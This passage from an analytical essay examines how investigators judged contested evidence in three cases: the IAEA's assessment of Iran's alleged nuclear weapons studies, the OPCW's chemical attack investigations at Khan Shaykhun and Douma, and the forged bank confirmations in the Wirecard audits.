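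Consistency becomes harder to fake as a set of documents grows. Any two documents can contradict each other, so a forger of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to get right, which is 15 pairs for six letters and 4,950 for 100. The alleged studies included everyday correspondence between staff, which is full of small facts that have to agree. That makes a careless forger like the one in the Niger case very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against forgery by a state intelligence service, which could have added a few pages to a genuine collection.

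The IAEA's own findings carried more weight because no supplier controlled them. The Agency had uncovered some attempts to buy relevant equipment. In 2007 it interviewed a member of a nuclear smuggling network, who said Iran had received bomb design information. It also confirmed that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, using three routes that included the expert himself. A member state said he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran said he had come to help make tiny industrial diamonds.

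These findings support the claim that Iran had access to the relevant knowledge, but they do not show that any particular letter or drawing is authentic. The word "overall" also allowed for some false items in a mostly genuine collection.

The Agency also counted Iran's conduct against it. It described many of Iran's answers as vague, incomplete or contradictory, and noted that in late 2003 and early 2004 Iran had cleared Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that had once housed a military physics centre. Iran said it had cleared the site to return the land to the city.

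### The case for forgery

Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued in 2009 that the United States had not handed over original documents because it had none, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. The lack of originals deserves some weight, since nobody can test the paper or ink of an electronic file. But it is as consistent with the account that the files came from a stolen laptop as it is with forgery.

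The journalist Gareth Porter objected more specifically, in Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), that the documents lacked the security markings and seals expected on secret papers, and that the IAEA seemed unconcerned. In the Niger case, the IAEA had compared the letters' form and signatures with real correspondence. That comparison was harder here because Iran held the genuine secret papers of the same kind.

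Porter's best evidence was a letter of May 2003 from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan. The letter had nothing to do with green salt, but the copy given to the IAEA had handwritten notes that mentioned people named elsewhere in the alleged studies. Iran showed inspectors the original, which had no notes. Soltanieh said the inspectors accepted it as authentic, and the IAEA confirmed in August 2009 that it had seen the original.

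The original shows that the letter was real and that someone wrote the notes on a copy. That person could have been a forger or an Iranian official who annotated a photocopy as part of routine work. The notes therefore cannot link Kimia Maadan to a weapons project without other evidence. The supplier clearly had access to at least one genuine Iranian business letter, which makes a crude invention less likely but gives a skilled forger a real document to work from.

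There were also doubts inside the IAEA. IPS's *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009) described a split between Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, whose side supported the documents, and colleagues who remained sceptical. An unnamed diplomat told IPS that the documents had not met ElBaradei's standards of evidence. Common Dreams (2009) added that the same documents were central to a leaked draft by the safeguards department. ElBaradei left office in late 2009. The Agency made its finding of overall credibility under his successor, Yukiya Amano, but it had also received more information by then, so the change of director may not fully explain the change of view.

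### The dispute over the state-level concept

The argument over using other states' intelligence soon widened. Under its *state-level concept*, the IAEA plans and evaluates safeguards for a country as a whole, whereas it once worked mainly facility by facility. It considers all the relevant information it has, which can include satellite images, trade data and reports from other governments.

From 2012 Russia led objections to the concept at the IAEA, and several other states shared its concerns. They feared that an innocent country could come under suspicion because a rival's intelligence service had accused it, and that the accused might never see the evidence. They also feared that states with large intelligence services would gain influence over a supposedly neutral inspectorate. Russia wanted conclusions to depend on facts that inspectors had established themselves and could defend openly.

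The IAEA replied in papers to its Board in 2013 and 2014 that the concept gave inspectors no new legal rights, that its own verification in the field remained central, and that it would assess information from other states critically before using it. Its founding statute also invites members to share information they think would help the Agency. The IAEA's General Conference took note of these assurances in 2014, but Russia remained concerned.

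A natural compromise is for inspectors to use intelligence to choose where to look, but to base their conclusions on their own measurements. The IAEA could then have used the American pictures of North Korea. This works less well for activities that leave no physical trace. If engineers simulate a bomb on a computer, there may be nothing for an inspector to measure years later, and the inspector must either rely partly on supplied evidence or reach no conclusion.

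### The final assessment of December 2015

In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed to settle the outstanding questions by the end of the year. Iran supplied written explanations, met the Agency's experts and allowed some visits. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) then concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003 "as a coordinated effort". Some activities took place later, but outside any coordinated effort.

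According to the Agency, the work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills and capabilities. The Agency had no credible indications that such work took place after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with it. Its findings varied considerably by subject.

| Subject | What the IAEA could examine | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green salt and uranium supply | A uranium mine, nuclear material accounts | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared |
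| Fast detonators | Iran's explanations, a video, lists of accidents | Relevant to a bomb, with growing civilian and conventional military uses |
| System for setting off explosives at many points | Devices that Iran displayed | Relevant to a bomb and to a few other uses |
| Explosives chamber at the Parchin military site | The building, samples, satellite images | No chamber there in 2015; Iran's account of the building unsupported |
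| Computer modelling of a bomb | Iranian publications, a doctoral thesis, states' reports | Iran did it before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in incomplete and fragmented form |
| Fitting the new payload to the missile | Videos of three workshops, visits to two | The two visited exist and match the documents; no other new information |
| Test preparations and the warhead's firing system | No new material | No new information since 2011 |

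How strongly the workshop visits support the documents' authenticity depends on who might have forged them. As an invented example, suppose 95% of genuine document sets of this kind would describe real workshops correctly. A careless outsider might do so in 10% of forgeries, so a correct description would be 9.5 times as likely if the set were genuine. An intelligence service with good sources in Iran might do so in 90% of forgeries, which would lower the ratio to about 1.06. Anyone who suspected that a state had forged the documents should therefore have changed their view very little after the visits.

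The documents on the green salt project are similarly hard to judge. The IAEA found the process design technically flawed and worse than the one Iran already had in its declared programme. This supports the argument that the documents were forged, because a competent weapons programme would presumably have used the better design. But a secret project cut off from the civilian experts could also have produced a poor one.

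Member states had told the IAEA that Iran installed a large steel cylinder at Parchin in 2000 for explosive tests. The IAEA asked for access in February 2012. Over the following years, commercial satellite images appeared to show Iran covering and rebuilding the main building, demolishing five others and scraping the ground. Inspectors reached the building in September 2015 and found recent refurbishment but no cylinder.

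Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives. The samples contained none of the explosive compounds or precursors that long-term storage would have left. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. The Agency said it had made sure that the samples came from the right place and had maintained the chain of custody. But Iranian staff took some of the samples without inspectors present, which the stricter custody rule for chemical weapons samples would not have allowed.

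Iran also produced an aerial photograph to dispute the pictures of the cylinder. The Agency obtained new satellite images from other sources that supported the earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. The Agency concluded that Iran's work there since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification. The rebuilding is suspicious, but it also destroyed the evidence that might have shown what Iran had done.

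The final assessment drew conclusions about Iran's activities from all the information together, without saying whether the alleged studies were authentic. It also weakened one earlier claim about a device for starting the chain reaction. The Board adopted a resolution on the assessment that month, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported, and closed its consideration of the issue.

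### The 2018 archive and the traces of uranium

In early 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of an archive on the old weapons work. On 30 April Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the material, which he said included about 55,000 pages and a similar number of files on compact discs. He said the programme had aimed to build five warheads. Iran called the material fake. The next day the IAEA (2018) responded by restating its 2015 findings.

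Israel shared the archive with the United States, European governments and the IAEA. A match between the archive and the alleged studies wouldn't prove either authentic to anyone who suspected Israel of involvement in the earlier documents. Israel's information was more useful in helping to identify places where inspectors could look for uranium.

The inspectors took wipe samples, as they had at Yongbyon. Someone inventing an accusation would be unlikely to name an undeclared site that turned out to contain traces of processed uranium. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the supplier knew something real about the site, unless somebody planted the particles, a possibility Iran has raised.

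The IAEA sampled a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, in 2019. The next year, after months of Iranian refusals, it sampled two more places, Varamin and Marivan. The samples from all three contained particles of processed uranium. Iran had not declared any of these sites. At Lavisan-Shian, the fourth place under investigation, the demolition and clearance had left little to sample.

The particles confirmed that uranium or contaminated equipment had been at the sites, but not how much there had been, why Iran had it or whether a given document was authentic. At Marivan, for example, the uranium was consistent both with the IAEA's belief that Iran had carried out explosive tests there in 2003 and with Iran's statement that another country had once run a mine and a laboratory at the site. In 2023 the IAEA accepted Iran's account as a possible explanation for the particles and stopped pursuing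 that question, but it did not withdraw its view about the tests.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s and used some undeclared nuclear material. It also concluded that Iran had stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from this programme at Turquzabad until 2018. This went further than the 2015 assessment on undeclared material, partly because of the samples. The IAEA also needed documents and other information to conclude that the programme was structured.

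Iran accused the Agency of relying on forged Israeli documents. The charge is strongest against the Agency's conclusions about purpose and organisation, and weakest against the particle evidence, which the Agency's own laboratories and their partners had analysed. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iranian officials said the Agency's report had given Israel a pretext.

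### Inspector access in 2026

The IAEA has not been able to visit the bombed nuclear sites since the strikes of June 2025, which the United States joined. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more facilities. In September 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The same month, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. At a Security Council meeting in October, Rafael Grossi, the Agency's current head, urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

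On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, replied that they were blaming the victim for the aggressor's acts, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Days earlier, a deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Grossi Rules Out Confirming Iran's Programme Is Peaceful Without Inspectors*).

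The Agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the 2025 strikes, and it now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material. If inspectors return, they can weigh and measure whatever they find. If any uranium is missing, they would have to work out whether it was destroyed, buried or moved. They would depend heavily on Iran's records and other states' intelligence for the months without inspections.

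## Samples and witnesses from chemical attacks in Syria

Investigators of a chemical attack may have soil, blood, wreckage and witnesses to examine, as well as documents. But the chemicals break down, the site may be behind a front line, and the first people to collect samples often live under the control of one side in the war.

In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The mission had no authority to say who had used them. A separate body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2017), had a mandate to identify perpetrators "to the greatest extent feasible". Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria* reports that the UN Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council remained deadlocked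 throughout 2017 over whether the Syrian government was responsible.

The joint body stopped work late that year. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself, with Russia, China and Syria among those against. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in 2019.

### From the crater to the laboratory

Ideally, OPCW inspectors reach the site soon after an attack, choose what to sample and record every step. OPCW (2017) describes the steps after sampling. The inspectors photograph each item as they pack and seal it. A team member stays with the samples, or tamper-proof seals protect them, and the team checks the seals and paperwork before each handover. At the OPCW Laboratory in Rijswijk, in the Netherlands, staff split most samples and send the parts to two *designated laboratories*, which have passed the organisation's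 proficiency tests. Staff can also include blind control samples, whose contents the designated laboratories don't know. If a laboratory reports nerve agent in a clean control, its other results are unreliable.

Splitting a sample between two laboratories protects against laboratory error, but not against sarin added before the inspectors received the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory wrongly finds sarin in 1 out of 100 clean samples, and that their errors are independent. Both will then be wrong about the same clean sample only once in 10,000 times. But if someone put sarin in the soil beforehand, both laboratories will correctly find it. The mission therefore puts great weight on when its own custody began.

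### Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun

On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack on Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, reportedly killed hundreds of people. UN inspectors took samples there themselves. Less than four weeks after the attack, they reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin (quoted in OPCW 2023, a later report on Douma).

Many people fell ill on 4 April 2017 in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria outside government control. A first team from the Fact-Finding Mission left within 24 hours for a neighbouring country where hospitals were treating casualties, and arrived in time for three autopsies. The mission never reached the town itself. It had no permission to visit when it first deployed, and the area was dangerous. The OPCW's Director-General later decided that a visit would add too little to justify the risk.

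The mission ended up with evidence from several suppliers, and its custody began at a different point for each.

| Evidence | Where the mission's custody began | What it still had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens from three autopsies | In the autopsy room, with the team watching | That the dead came from Khan Shaykhun |
| Blood from ten patients, urine from five | At the hospital, with the team watching | That the patients came from Khan Shaykhun |
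| Blood, urine and hair from medical staff inside Syria | At handover, 8 to 10 days after the attack | Whose samples they were, and how staff had stored them |
| Soil, clothing, two dead birds and hair from a goat | At handover, 8 to 9 days after the attack | Where and how people had collected them |
| Soil and metal fragments from the Syrian government | In June, after a government laboratory had analysed the samples | Where they came from, and what had happened to them since |

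The mission ranked evidence as primary, secondary or tertiary, partly by how many people had handled it. It asked suppliers to support their samples with photographs, video and testimony. This material gave the mission a good degree of confidence in most of the samples, but it acknowledged that it could not fully verify their history. It gave the most weight to specimens it had watched people take. Blood from seven of the ten patients tested positive, and the mission called its own biomedical evidence "incontrovertible".

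That word is fair for exposure to sarin or a very similar substance. The link to the town is less secure, because it depended on testimony from patients, rescuers and doctors, many of whom were found with help from aid groups and other organisations in the opposition area. Faking the whole case would have been far harder than spiking a soil sample, because it would have required real sarin victims, including some who died, and dozens of consistent interviews.

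Both the rebels and the government supplied environmental samples. According to The Century Foundation, the two sets gave identical test results and matched the OPCW's own biomedical samples, which eased doubts about tampering. Two sides at war are unlikely to have agreed on a forgery. But by then the government was not denying that sarin had been present in the town. One of the two witnesses it presented described a cloud over a "chemical warehouse", and the other said that an armed group had stored munitions and barrels in a house. Sarin in the soil was as consistent with that explanation as with an air attack. The matching samples were therefore good evidence that sarin was present, but almost no evidence of who had released it.

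The mission included the government witnesses' account but said it could not corroborate the account without interviewing more people like them. It thought the sarin release had probably begun at a crater in the road, but drew no firm conclusion about how the sarin had spread. At Ghouta, inspectors on the ground had identified the rockets.

Russia objected that nobody had inspected the town or the air base from which the attack had allegedly come. Truthdig's *Syria's Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, which is critical of the investigation, reports that Russia also pointed out that both team leaders were British. The lack of a site visit was a real weakness, particularly for establishing how the sarin was delivered. The leaders' nationality is a much weaker objection, because the samples went to more than one laboratory and Syria's own samples tested positive.

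### Douma before the inspectors arrived

Douma was the last opposition-held part of eastern Ghouta when reports of a chlorine attack spread on the evening of 7 April 2018. One yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof of an apartment building where 43 people died. Another lay on a bed on the top floor of an empty building nearby, in a room with a hole in its ceiling.

The armed group that controlled the town negotiated its surrender the next morning. Russian officers visited the rooftop site on 9 April, and Russian military police were patrolling the town by 12 April. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the rooftop on 21 April and the bedroom on 25 April. CSIS, an American think tank, writes of efforts to delay the mission's access.

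Opposition supporters could therefore have planted traces at the sites in the first few days, and Syria's Russian allies could have removed some later. But Russia was arguing that there had been no chemical attack, so it had no reason to add chlorine. Anyone who thinks the traces were planted has to explain how someone did it before the Russians took over.

In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It said it was "possible" that the gas had come from the two cylinders. The Investigation and Identification Team then investigated who was responsible. Syria never let this team visit the sites. It had told the OPCW in 2018 that the cylinders were in a secure place, but in July 2021 it reported that an airstrike had destroyed them. The team had to work from the mission's samples, measurements and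 photographs, and from what others supplied.

### Could someone have faked the chlorine?

Syria and Russia claimed that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. The team examined versions of this claim in which the groups filmed actors, brought in bodies from elsewhere, placed the cylinders by hand and spread household bleach or pesticide. It asked what physical traces each action would have left.

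Chlorine gas disappears within hours, but it reacts with materials around it and leaves chlorinated compounds behind. Chlorine atoms attach one at a time to compounds called phenols. Bleach can produce phenols with three chlorine atoms, but adding a fourth is much harder because each attached atom makes the molecule less reactive. Concentrated chlorine gas can add the fourth, but the team's chemist knew of no published case in which bleach had done so. Samples from both buildings contained tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms.

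Tetrachlorophenol also occurs as an impurity in an old wood preservative, but the main ingredient of that preservative was absent. The pattern of exposure also fitted a gas. On the roof and in the room beneath it, the team found phenols with three or four chlorine atoms. A sample from across the street had only phenols with one or two, and a control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount of any of these phenols. Wood near the floor showed more exposure than wood two metres up, as expected for a gas 2.5 times as heavy as air.

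Tetrachlorophenol is the marker that best distinguishes gas from bleach. At the rooftop building, it was found in a piece of concrete that a third party had collected on 8 April. The team reconstructed the concrete's chain of custody up to its arrival at a designated laboratory in July, but no inspector had seen it collected. At the bedroom site, the inspectors found tetrachlorophenol in samples they had taken themselves from a pillow cover and paint on the wall.

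In a separate test, conifer wood from both buildings contained trichlorophenol, the three-chlorine form, and bornyl chloride, which forms when chlorine reacts with a substance in conifer resin. Chlorine gas produces both. To imitate this, a stager would have had to treat the wood with bleach and with hydrochloric acid, rinsing it thoroughly between the two. According to the team's chemist, the scientific literature had not yet described this pair of markers in conifer wood, so a stager was unlikely to have known to fake them.

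Someone staging an attack also could not know what the inspectors would sample. If 80% of the objects in a room had been treated, the chance that ten objects picked at random were all treated would be only about 11%. The inspectors did not pick at random, but the team reported that no result conflicted with a release of gas from the cylinders.

The case against bleach is strong, but one step relies on the lack of any published report that bleach can add the fourth chlorine atom. An experiment with bleach and similar concrete would have been better evidence.

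Even perfect chemical evidence would not rule out another kind of staging, in which someone could have carried full chlorine cylinders into the buildings and opened them. In 2019 Russia said it did not contest that the cylinders may have contained chlorine. After that, the important disagreement was over how the cylinders had got there.

### Dropped or carried?

Only Syrian and Russian forces controlled the airspace over Douma, and the team found no conclusive evidence that anyone other than the Syrian air force was flying the helicopters seen there that evening. So if the cylinders fell from a helicopter, the Syrian air force very likely dropped them.

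At the bedroom site, the team's experts estimated from the damage that the cylinder had hit the roof at 50 to 60 metres per second. Without air resistance, an object that falls from height h lands at a speed of

v = √(2gh),

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A fall of 140 metres, the team's minimum for this cylinder, gives about 52 metres per second. The only nearby building tall enough to drop it from was at most 15.6 metres higher, which gives about 17.5 metres per second and roughly an eighth of the energy needed. No adjacent building at the rooftop site was taller.

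To place the cylinders by hand, people would have had to carry assemblies weighing nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs during heavy shelling, without anyone recording it. They would also have needed matching holes. The team thought this highly unlikely, and noted that the dents in both cylinders and the bent steel in the concrete were consistent with a fall from a considerable height.

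One cylinder landed nose down and the other almost flat. The team's expert simulated almost 80,000 drops and found that a four-degree change in the angle at which a cylinder left the helicopter was enough to produce this difference. The simulations show that a helicopter drop could have produced what inspectors found, but not how likely that was, because a model with several adjustable inputs can fit many outcomes.

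Flight records show five helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23 and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. The match is useful, but observers counted about 90 helicopter take-offs from Dumayr that day, so someone staging an attack would not have had to wait long for a helicopter to pass overhead. Metal frames with fins and wheels, like those found with the cylinders, had also appeared at earlier chlorine attacks that the team attributed to the Syrian air force. Someone could have copied or salvaged such frames, although the team found no evidence of this.

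The team also considered whether the victims had died elsewhere. Witnesses reported no wounds on the bodies, and verified images showed none. The stiffness of the bodies implied that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out. This helps establish when they died more than where, for which the location of the bodies was better evidence. Many were on the stairs and the first and second floors, and survivors said that people had gone up from the basement, as local advice for chemical attacks recommended. The people who went up did not know that the gas was coming from the roof. In two independent models of the gas, every floor became lethal within three minutes.

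### The leaked engineering assessment

An "Engineering Assessment" by an OPCW staff member concluded that someone had more likely placed both cylinders by hand. CSIS reports that WikiLeaks published documents from two dissenters in October 2019. An inquiry found that the two had misrepresented their connections to the organisation and the Douma investigation and had deliberately breached confidentiality. Those findings may have justified disciplining them, but were not evidence about physical questions such as whether a cylinder would fit through a hole.

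The Investigation and Identification Team did address the engineering. The assessment had calculated that a falling cylinder would have gone through the roof of the apartment building, whereas the actual cylinder had stuck in it. But the calculation assumed a drop from at least 500 metres and gave no reason for that figure. OPCW replied that the result could at best show that the drop was lower. This is a good reply because, if air resistance is ignored, a fall from 500 metres delivers almost three times the energy of a fall from 175 metres, the team's minimum for a direct hit on that roof.

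The assessment also argued that the second cylinder could not have passed through the bedroom ceiling with its valve intact. The team put the undamaged assembly at 167.5 centimetres and the hole at 166. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the frame, so the team estimated that only about 150 centimetres had needed to fit.

The team was less convincing about how the cylinder got onto the bed, which was not directly under the hole. One of its experts thought it "conceivable" that the cylinder had turned, bounced off the floor and landed there. The experts saw no hole in the floor, though rubble may have hidden minor damage. The bounce is possible but unconfirmed. The cylinder's strange final position is not strong evidence of staging, because a falling object has to end up somewhere.

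### What "reasonable grounds" means

In January 2023 the team concluded that there were *reasonable grounds* to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. This standard requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, and is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts commonly require. The team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. OPCW (2020), the team's first report, applied the same standard to attacks at Ltamenah.

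The team based its conclusion on how the evidence fitted together, and it took several steps to keep the different lines of evidence separate. It hired ten experts and specialists, and most of the main scientific advisers had not worked on Douma before. The toxicologist received anonymised accounts from 55 people. Forensic specialists examined the data embedded in photographs and videos, which the mission at Khan Shaykhun had not done. Even so, most of the experts depended on the same visits by the same inspectors, so one wrong measurement from April 2018 could make several of their analyses wrong.

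The team also heard that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats. It did not approach people if contact would endanger them, so its 66 witness statements probably leave out some of the people who knew most. It was also cautious in not counting the intimidation as evidence of who was responsible, so it did not have to guess why someone was frightened.

Syria and Russia did not offer a detailed rival account. Syria had not answered the team's December 2021 request for information when the report came out. Russia replied in February 2022 that the OPCW's members had exceeded their powers by creating the team, so it had no duty to cooperate. This objection concerns the team's authority and would apply even if every measurement were correct. Both governments had also argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless. But people with knowledge of the surrender talks told the team that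 the attack's effect on civilians had helped persuade the armed group to give up.

The government that had refused the team access fell in December 2024. Witnesses who feared it may now be easier to interview, and inspectors may be able to examine the buildings again. They cannot examine the cylinders if those were destroyed, as Syria reported.

### Attacks on the investigators' reputation

Some of the campaign over Douma was about evidence, such as the hole in the ceiling, but much of it was about the people who handled the evidence. CSIS cites research finding that networks of automated and fake accounts in Syria, Russia and Iran tried to discredit both the OPCW and the White Helmets. Such accusations can do more damage than a single forged document, because someone who believes them will also reject the next sample from the same people.

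The accounts also spread several incompatible stories. Contradictions count against the party that produces them in an ordinary investigation, but they may not matter in a disinformation campaign, because the aim can be to persuade people that nobody knows what happened. CSIS cites an Atlantic Council study of 487,000 posts about Douma from 10 to 16 April 2018, which found that supporters of the Syrian president wrote six of the ten most shared posts. The study measured how widely posts were shared, not whether people believed them, and CSIS says that the effect of such campaigns is hard to establish.

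The OPCW made the problem worse by taking almost a year to publish its final report on Douma. In the meantime, open-source investigators at Bellingcat and *The New York Times* used public photographs and videos to work out what had probably happened. Readers could check much of that material, but they cannot check the OPCW's confidential witness statements, even if there are good reasons to protect the witnesses.

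In response, the team relied only on facts it could corroborate and published its reasons for rejecting each version of the staging claim. It also answered the engineering assessment point by point instead of dismissing it as part of the campaign. A verifier that treats all criticism as disinformation may miss a mistake that one of its own staff has found. But the team's answer came more than three years after the leak, when the claim of a cover-up had already reached mainstream media.

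## Forged bank confirmations in the Wirecard audits

Financial auditors trust a bank's letter more if it comes straight from the bank, much as chemical weapons inspectors give the most weight to samples they watched someone take. The auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, relied for years on letters about trustee accounts in Asia, and €1.9 billion supposedly held in those accounts turned out to be missing.

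### How an external confirmation works

A company's staff can alter or forge a bank statement before they give it to the auditor. To avoid relying on their copy, the auditor can request an *external confirmation*, which an outside party that knows the facts sends directly to her. Since 1939, auditors in the United States have generally had to confirm customers' debts this way. The PCAOB, the board that sets American auditing standards, traces the requirement to the McKesson & Robbins fraud, in which the company reported fictitious stock and customer debts (PCAOB, 2023). Its auditors missed them because they had not written to the customers.

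Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the current American standard, the auditor works through these steps:

1. She chooses which items to confirm and finds someone who knows about them, taking into account any reason that person has to mislead her.
2. She makes sure the address is right and sends the request herself.
3. She receives the reply herself. If it goes to the client, she asks the sender to send it again, directly to her. A spoken answer alone counts as no reply.
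4. She looks for signs that someone intercepted the exchange, such as a reply from a different address, and follows up any difference from the client's books.

With a *blank form*, the bank fills in the balance itself, so a careless clerk can't simply agree with the client's figure. Fewer people reply to blank forms because they take more work. With a *negative confirmation*, the recipient replies only if they disagree. This is much weaker evidence, since silence might mean agreement or an unopened letter, and British rules now forbid it.

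### The money in the trustee accounts

Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. Part of its business was *third-party acquiring*, in which it referred merchants to partner firms that processed card payments and owed Wirecard a share of the fees. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* says that, on paper, the Asian part of this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits.

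The partners supposedly paid most of what they owed into accounts held by a trustee, as security against losses they might suffer. The trustee, a Singapore firm called Citadelle, sent Wirecard's auditor, EY, letters confirming the balances. The letters gave a total for each Wirecard company but no individual payments.

KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) compared the trustee's quarterly letters with Wirecard's books for 2016 to 2018 and found no discrepancies. But Wirecard's bookkeepers had used those letters to make the entries, so the books would have matched the letters whether or not the money existed.

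EY had at least two chances to notice a problem in 2016. That March, a director of Citadelle nearly exposed the truth, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), which drew on documents and testimony from the chief witness in the Wirecard trial. People in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate their stories. Wirecard managers rushed to explain the trustee's statement, and he then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash.

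The second opportunity was a confirmation dated 2 December 2016. At the request of Germany's parliament, a team from the accounting firm Rödl & Partner examined EY's files and described its findings in *Addendum zu unserem Bericht vom 16. April 2021* (2021). The confirmation lacked the account numbers that earlier ones had given. The team thought this and two other irregularities could justify doubts about the confirmation's reliability. Parliament's committee had also asked about signatures on a confirmation of that date, which it described as recognisably manipulated.

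The team's main report, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), found that EY had studied the third-party model intensively. But an auditor can understand a client's explanation of its business very well and still have no evidence that the business exists.

### KPMG's attempt to find the money

In October 2019, after the *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's revenues, the company's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG asked for statements from the bank that supposedly held the trustee accounts but never received them. Wirecard said the trustee had ended its contract with the company in late 2019 and no longer answered inquiries.

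KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments through bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary. For another €1 billion or so, about 92% of the total, it had only the trustee's letters.

A law firm in Asia had supposedly taken over as trustee in December 2019 and moved the money to two other banks. KPMG received three kinds of evidence about the new accounts.

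| Evidence | How it reached KPMG | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Account statements | Electronic copies, in February and March 2020 | Whether the money was Wirecard's, since they named only the new trustee |
| A branch employee's statement that one bank held the money for Wirecard | Spoken, during a visit on 4 March | Whether the bank's central records agreed |
| Bank letters dated 16 and 17 March | Scans from EY | Whether the banks had really issued them |

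At one bank, the letters gave balances €1,000 lower than the account statements. KPMG was told that the new trustee had put in €1,000 of its own money to open each account, and that the bank's letters left this out. This explanation was sensible, but it only reconciled the two documents with each other. KPMG wanted answers from the bank offices that normally handle such inquiries, but it had received none when it finished its report in April, because of delays attributed to the coronavirus.

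KPMG also had more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. The totals differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%, and KPMG had found no reason for significant doubt about the records' authenticity. It stressed that this work was unfinished, and planned to ask merchants to confirm a sample of the transactions. That would have been a much better test, because Wirecard had supplied the records and its partners had written the statements.

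KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. But Wirecard told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that no incriminating evidence had emerged. Five days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), it claimed that the revenues had been verified by the standard of an annual audit, and listed the trustee's confirmations among the documents supplied.

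In June, the two banks named on the papers, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were fake. On 18 June the company admitted that EY could not find enough evidence for the €1.9 billion, according to *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), the AfD's dissenting opinion in the parliamentary inquiry. Wirecard soon filed for insolvency, and its administrator found that the Asian third-party business had probably never existed. The defence of Markus Braun, the former chief executive, disputes this in *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, its reply to the criminal charges. It argues that the business produced real revenue and that Braun knew nothing of any manipulation.

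### Where the auditors lost their independence from the client

EY made its mistake at the first step, when it chose whom to ask. The money was supposed to be at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, but EY accepted confirmations from a trustee who worked for Wirecard. Even if EY had checked the trustee's address and received every letter directly from him, it would have had only his word about what was in the bank. KPMG found no evidence that anyone had assessed his reliability before his appointment.

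EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in response to criticism that it did not request documents from OCBC. These laws are an obstacle, but bank secrecy usually protects the customer, who can waive it. A trustee who was willing to confirm the balance to EY could have authorised the bank to do the same. If he had refused, EY would have had good reason to doubt his letters.

By spring 2020 the auditors still had not established that the banks named on the papers had issued them. The branch employee's statement did not establish this either, because a forger may be able to deceive or recruit one person at a branch, which is much easier than changing the bank's central records.

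Germany's audit regulator, APAS (2023), found breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred the firm from accepting new audits of public-interest companies for two years. The decision was open to appeal. The regulator was not legally allowed to name the firm, but Reuters' *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over scandal* (2023) identified it as EY from Wirecard's annual reports.

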